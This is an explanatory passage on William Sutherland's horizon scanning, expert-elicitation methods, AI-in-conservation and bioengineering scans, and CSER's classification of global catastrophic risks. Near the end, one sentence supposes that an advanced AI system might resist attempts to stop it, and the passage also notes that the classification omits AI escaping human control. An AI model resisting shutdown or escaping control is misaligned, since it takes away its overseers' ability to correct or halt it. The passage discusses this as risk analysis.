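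Horizon scanning is also in some tension with Sutherland's other main project, Conservation Evidence. Wintle and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Schultz that horizon scanning contradicts evidence-based policy because it deliberately looks for issues that lack solid evidence. The two can work together if policymakers use scans only to choose what to investigate, then rely on evidence to choose how to respond. Problems arise if a government treats an issue's place on the list as proof of a threat.

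Influence on policy is even harder to show. The first global scan drew attention to the risks of nanosilver, tiny silver particles that manufacturers add to products to kill bacteria, and a European Commission scientific committee published an opinion on its health effects in 2014. An earlier scan had also covered fishing with electric currents, which the European Parliament voted to ban in January 2018. Yet *A horizon scan of emerging issues for global conservation in 2019* treats the speed of that vote as a sign that researchers and policy makers already knew about the practice, and adds that the fishing continued much as before.

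The Natural Environment Research Council made the clearest direct use of the scans, drawing on them in its strategic planning. The whole exercise had a budget of £9,000 a year in 2019, so even a small influence would make it worthwhile. Sutherland said in Marist Circle's *Researchers Identify Top Biological Conservation Issues of 2024* that the panel is "reasonably good" at spotting issues that people may want to think about. The evidence supports that, but it does not show that the scans have changed later outcomes.

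### One hundred questions

Sutherland has used a similar process to find out which questions policy makers want scientists to answer. In a British exercise published in 2006, he and his colleagues collected 1,003 ecological questions from at least 654 policy makers and academics. Workshop participants cut the list to 100, and representatives of the policy organisations made the final choice. The representatives preferred broad questions, but scientists are usually better at answering narrow ones, so each question still had to be turned into something a researcher could study.

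The group then compiled a worldwide list of 100 conservation questions in 2008. In *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues later checked how much attention the questions had received. They used a questionnaire to judge how relevant each question still was, and the number of review papers as a rough measure of research effort. They found that some highly relevant questions had attracted few reviews. Most of these questions concerned fresh water, how the structure of societies affects people's dealings with nature, or the effects of conservation actions, which are the subject of Conservation Evidence.

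Others now use AI in exercises of this kind. For *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026), an AI-assisted analysis of 87 sources found more than 8,000 research gaps. Gathering these is the step that takes people longest. An expert panel then reduced the gaps to 127 questions, and existing and planned EU research substantially covers only 27% of them.

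### Mark Burgman and the use of experts

The scans depend on expert judgement, and Sutherland has worked with the ecologist and risk analyst Mark Burgman on how to improve it. They co-wrote *Strategic foresight* (Cook, Inayatullah and colleagues, 2014), which treats horizon scanning as one of several tools for exploring possible futures and deciding how to act.

They also wrote two short pieces for *Nature*. In "Twenty tips for interpreting scientific claims" (2013), Sutherland, Burgman and the statistician David Spiegelhalter gave politicians and their advisers basic knowledge for questioning scientists. They explained, for example, that large samples are usually better than small ones and that two things can rise together without one causing the other.

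In "Use experts wisely" (2015), Sutherland and Burgman argued that an expert's age, reputation and number of publications are poor guides to how well that person can estimate something, and that expertise falls off quickly outside a person's speciality. They recommended using varied groups, keeping confident members from dominating, and testing experts on questions with known answers. The horizon scans follow much of this advice but do not test their members.

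Structured expert elicitation goes further than a scan by having experts give numerical estimates. A scan may identify an invasive plant as worth attention, but an official deciding whether to ban it needs to know how likely it is to spread. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Burgman helped to develop, has the same two private rounds with a discussion in between, and the organisers average the second set of answers.

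Experts tend to be too sure of themselves, and if they give a best guess first, they may draw too narrow a range around it. The protocol therefore asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, and finally how confident the expert is that the true value lies within the range.

Suppose an expert thinks that between 30 and 60 pairs of a bird will remain at a site in five years, with a best guess of 40, and is 60% confident in that range. To compare this with other people's answers, the organisers can stretch every range to 80% confidence. They multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

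40 − (10 × 80/60) ≈ 27 and 40 + (20 × 80/60) ≈ 67.

The range becomes 27 to 67. This stretching is a rule of thumb, since real uncertainty may not grow in a straight line, but it makes the experts easier to test. If their 80% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, they are overconfident, and anyone using their advice should allow for that.

Wintle and colleagues report that Delphi methods have produced better forecasts and group judgements than traditional meetings. This supports the way the scans collect opinions, but it is not direct evidence that the scans pick the right issues.

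### A scan of AI in conservation

Burgman and Sutherland worked together again on *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a horizon scan published in December 2024. Sam Reynolds, who works with Sutherland on evidence reviews, led the scan, and the University of Cambridge lists 27 authors. An international panel of conservation scientists and AI specialists chose 21 ideas for using AI that they considered likely to bring significant benefits. The annual scans are broader and look for anything important that few people know about, good or bad.

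One idea was to use image and sound recognition to find species that scientists have not yet recorded. Another was to combine data such as satellite images and field recordings in one model that predicts where wildlife will decline. The panel also saw uses for AI in monitoring the wildlife trade and reducing conflict between people and animals.

The 2024 panel selected its 21 ideas for their benefits and discussed the risks separately, so the list is a guide to what is worth trying and does not show whether AI will help conservation overall. The panel warned of "AI colonialism", in which wealthy countries and companies control the tools while poorer countries supply the data and have little say. It also feared that conservationists would lose essential skills. In the scan for 2026, Sutherland and colleagues raised a similar concern that money may go to large organisations that can do research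 from a distance, at the expense of local knowledge and field skills.

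## Work with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price founded CSER in 2012, according to CSER's *About us*. It studies risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including those from biotechnology, artificial intelligence and environmental damage. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015.

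No first-hand account of how Sutherland came to work with CSER appears to have been published, so this account relies on papers, project pages and funding notes. As part of its research on extreme technological risk, CSER planned a project on horizon scanning and foresight with Sutherland, and another on ethics with the economist Partha Dasgupta. The web page for the wider programme, *managing extreme technological risks*, lists one of the annual conservation scans among its outputs.

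Bonnie Wintle, who studies how to collect expert judgement, was one of that scan's authors. Wintle wrote *Strategic foresight* (2014) with Sutherland and Burgman a year before CSER's first researchers arrived, and also worked with Burgman on the IDEA protocol. Wintle was at CSER by 2017 and at the University of Melbourne by 2020. Wintle and Burgman's joint papers do not show whether Burgman trained Wintle.

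Sutherland seems to have been a collaborator and adviser to CSER rather than an employee. A 2018 paper lists all six authors, including Sutherland, under CSER, but a footnote gives his Cambridge post in zoology. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the paper, while Arcadia, a charitable fund, paid for Sutherland's own work. CSER also lists him on its advisory board, with Rees and Tallinn, but does not say when he joined.

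### Two scans of bioengineering

The first large joint project applied Sutherland's scanning procedure to bioengineering. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) looked for little-known developments that could affect society over about the next 20 years. Sutherland is the last of the paper's 29 authors. The 27 participants, all from Britain or the United States, proposed 70 issues and scored them privately. They took 34 of these to a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016 and narrowed the list to 20.

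Broad topics tend to score well because they cover so much. To keep the proposals specific, the organisers sent everyone an example written at five levels of detail. "Research that could be used for good or harm" was too broad, a single meeting about such research was too narrow, and changes in the rules for one type of experiment were about right.

The organisers combined the scores differently from the current conservation scans, which use ranks. They converted each score to a z-score:

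z = (score − that person's average score) / that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores are spread, so z-scores, like ranks, correct for differences in how people mark. In the earlier invented example of Ann, Ben and Cara, the average z-scores are 0.81 for issue A, 0.17 for B, −0.07 for D and −0.90 for C. The order is the same as with ranks, but D is now close behind B. Z-scores keep some information about how strongly people feel, so Cara's enthusiasm for D counts for more than it does with ranks.

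The participants agreed only weakly in the first round. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored 0.15, and the median correlation between two people's rankings was 0.11. Wintle and colleagues call the agreement "substantial" and highly significant. It was certainly greater than expected by chance, but another group might well have chosen a rather different list.

The final issues included crops that photosynthesise more efficiently, human genome editing, vaccines grown in plants, military funding of research and the security of automated laboratories. Health featured more than the environment, even though the participants' work tended to be in food, farming and the environment.

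The list does not rank dangers. The group left out extreme risks from small, malicious groups because people in the field already discussed them widely. That makes sense in a search for new issues, but it means a scan can omit the risks that a centre like CSER most wants to prevent.

*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents. Luke Kemp of CSER led it, and Sutherland ran the discussion at the October 2019 workshop. The group cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The steps were nearly the same as in the earlier scan, though the 2020 paper describes the method as the IDEA protocol and the 2017 paper credits the procedure to Sutherland and his colleagues.

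The organisers also secretly appointed four "devil's advocates", two to propose more speculative issues and two to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Four of the nine speculative issues reached the final list, compared with 16 of the other 74 or so. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that panels will take unusual ideas seriously if somebody has the job of proposing them.

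Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that the discussion worked. The change may partly reflect different people scoring, because 13 of the 38 participants missed the workshop, and it does not necessarily mean that the list improved. The final issues were not especially obscure, since on average 69% of participants had already heard of them. The conservation scan for 2026 treated anything above 55% as too familiar, although specialists in bioengineering would naturally know more about their own field.

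The second list differed considerably from the first. Kemp and colleagues attributed this to a broader definition of bioengineering, new research and new participants, who made up half the group. They also reported progress on several of the 2017 issues. A Chinese researcher had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes, and a separate team had engineered plants that produced about 20% more biomass in the field.

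A third example is "platform" technologies, which let researchers adapt one vaccine design to many diseases. The 2017 group included them but expected them to matter most in more than ten years. Covid-19 made them important within three. Kemp and colleagues did not check all 20 issues, so these examples do not give a success rate.

There is little evidence that either scan changed policy. CSER noted in a February 2020 progress report that the first had been the subject of a presentation at the Biological Weapons Convention, but no decision seems to have been traced to it, and there is no comparable record for the 2020 scan. The 2017 organisers deliberately left policy makers out of the panel and suggested involving them in a later exercise to decide which issues governments could act on.

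### Classifying global catastrophes

Sutherland co-wrote *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018) with Avin, Wintle, Julius Weitzdörfer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rees. The paper divides each scenario into three parts to show what different disasters have in common. Early researchers on catastrophic risk had typically studied one disaster at a time, tracing how it could kill a large part of humanity.

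The first part is the critical system that fails. A critical system is anything whose disruption beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples include a stable climate, working human cells, food supplies and public institutions.

The second part is how the harm spreads worldwide, because a failed harvest in one region is not a global catastrophe. Wind and ocean currents can carry dust or toxins. Viruses and computer worms copy themselves, and air travel or the internet can carry them much faster.

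The third part is the failure to prevent or limit the harm. Individuals may think only of the short term, institutions may have bad incentives, and countries may not cooperate. The paper's example of bad incentives is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Before the accident, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

If a large asteroid hit Earth because nobody had the technology to deflect it, that lack of technology would be the failure of prevention. The spread would be the dust from the impact circling the globe. The critical system would be the food supply, because the dust would block sunlight for so long that crops would fail and people could not make up the loss.

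A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and cause famine. Deflecting asteroids would help with only one of these three disasters, but a way to produce food without sunlight would help with all of them. Avin and colleagues argue that people who study the disasters separately may undervalue a solution common to all three. They do not conclude that food research should come first, since that also depends on how likely each disaster is and how well each measure works for its cost.

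The third part also separates scenarios that are otherwise similar. A pandemic that starts because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases may harm people and spread in the same way as one that starts with a laboratory accident, but the first calls for better veterinary surveillance and the second for safer laboratories. The paper sorts eight scenarios by critical system and method of spread, but leaves the third part out of its table because there would be too many subdivisions. The part that officials can most directly change is therefore the least developed.

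Artificial intelligence has a small place in the scheme. The paper lists accidents with advanced AI, and its use as a weapon, among the "more speculative" scenarios. "Weaponised artificial intelligence" is one of the eight in the table, but the table omits AI that escapes human control, which now looks like a large gap. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review written at CSER, includes "uncontrollable" or "unaligned" AI among the commonly cited existential risks. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord considered unaligned AI the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe this century, with a probability of about 1 in 10, although critics call his estimates subjective.

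The three-part scheme can accommodate such a scenario, but not neatly. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system might resist attempts to stop it, which would make the threat and the failure of prevention hard to analyse separately.

### What Sutherland contributed

The paper does not say who contributed what, so it is impossible to tell which ideas in the classification came from Sutherland. Avin is the first and corresponding author. Parts of the paper resemble Sutherland's other work. It proposes that experts write short summaries of the evidence on each system and put them in a central, regularly updated collection, much as Conservation Evidence does for wildlife. It also suggests using horizon scanning to keep the classification current, and cites Sutherland's 2009 paper with Woodroof.

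These similarities are not proof. Wintle also worked on foresight, and the authors cite encyclopedias of philosophy and international law as the models for their collection of summaries. Sutherland's contribution to the bioengineering scans is much clearer, because the first paper names him as a developer of the procedure and the second as the person who ran the workshop.

### Are the categories arbitrary?

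Luke Kemp, who led the second bioengineering scan, and Carla Zoe Cremer criticise the field of existential risk in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that its most influential approach, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", uses arbitrary categories of risk, depends on an unrepresentative set of moral views and neglects advances in risk assessment from other fields. They want researchers to be open about their moral assumptions, bring in more varied perspectives and make decisions about risk more democratic.

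Some other classifications are more open to the charge of arbitrariness than the one Sutherland co-wrote. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". A bang is a sudden extinction, but the other three depend on whether humanity develops into a "posthuman" form and how well that turns out. Somebody who does not value a posthuman future has little reason to divide risks this way. Avin, Sutherland and their colleagues ask what breaks, how the damage spreads and why nobody stops it, and people can use these questions whatever they think about the distant future.

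Their categories are still partly a matter of choice. The authors admit that the critical systems overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, is closely tied to the carbon and water cycles. They picked the eight scenarios because they were familiar and plausible and covered both natural and human causes. The table highlights systems that several scenarios threaten, so different systems might have stood out if the authors had split the food supply into farming and fishing, or replaced the asteroid with a cyberattack.

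The authors argue that the scheme is useful even if its boundaries are imperfect. They drew the categories partly along the lines of academic subjects, so that a government facing a new threat could quickly see which experts it needs. Unusual combinations of system and method of spread may also point to dangers that nobody has studied. They present the classification as something for others to correct and extend, and accept that even a thorough search of it could miss a disaster. These are good reasons to use the table as a checklist but weaker reasons to use it to set priorities, because the number of scenarios in a box depends so much on where the authors drew its boundaries.

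### How CSER has used the classification

CSER regularly uses the classification in its work. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues recommended it to a parliamentary committee examining how the government deals with extreme risks. They applied its three parts to climate change: emissions damage agriculture, the global weather system spreads the effects, and conflicting interests stop countries from fixing the problem.

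They also used the scheme to argue that the government should strengthen systems that many threats could damage, such as electricity, food and information sharing, instead of planning for each threat separately. In the same submission, they list horizon scanning with the IDEA protocol among CSER's methods and ask the government to do more regular scanning. The submission does not show that officials used these ideas.

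CSER listed the 2018 paper first among the research behind its case study for the 2021 REF, the national assessment of British university research. In the introduction to the 2024 reprint, Avin, Wintle and colleagues' *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, the paper is credited with providing a framework "for much of CSER's research". *Democratising Risk* is the preceding chapter in the book that contains the reprint.

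The scheme has also reached an international audience through the 2025 review, which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned. In it, Sundaram and Mani explain the three parts in detail and argue that classifications based on causes and processes are more useful for preventing disasters than those based on how bad the outcome would be. They also describe newer work that goes further, including a study of places where a moderate volcanic eruption could cut several shipping routes and undersea cables at once. But Sundaram and Mani both work at CSER, and Sundaram helped write the evidence to Parliament, so most of this record is of the centre using and promoting its own framework.
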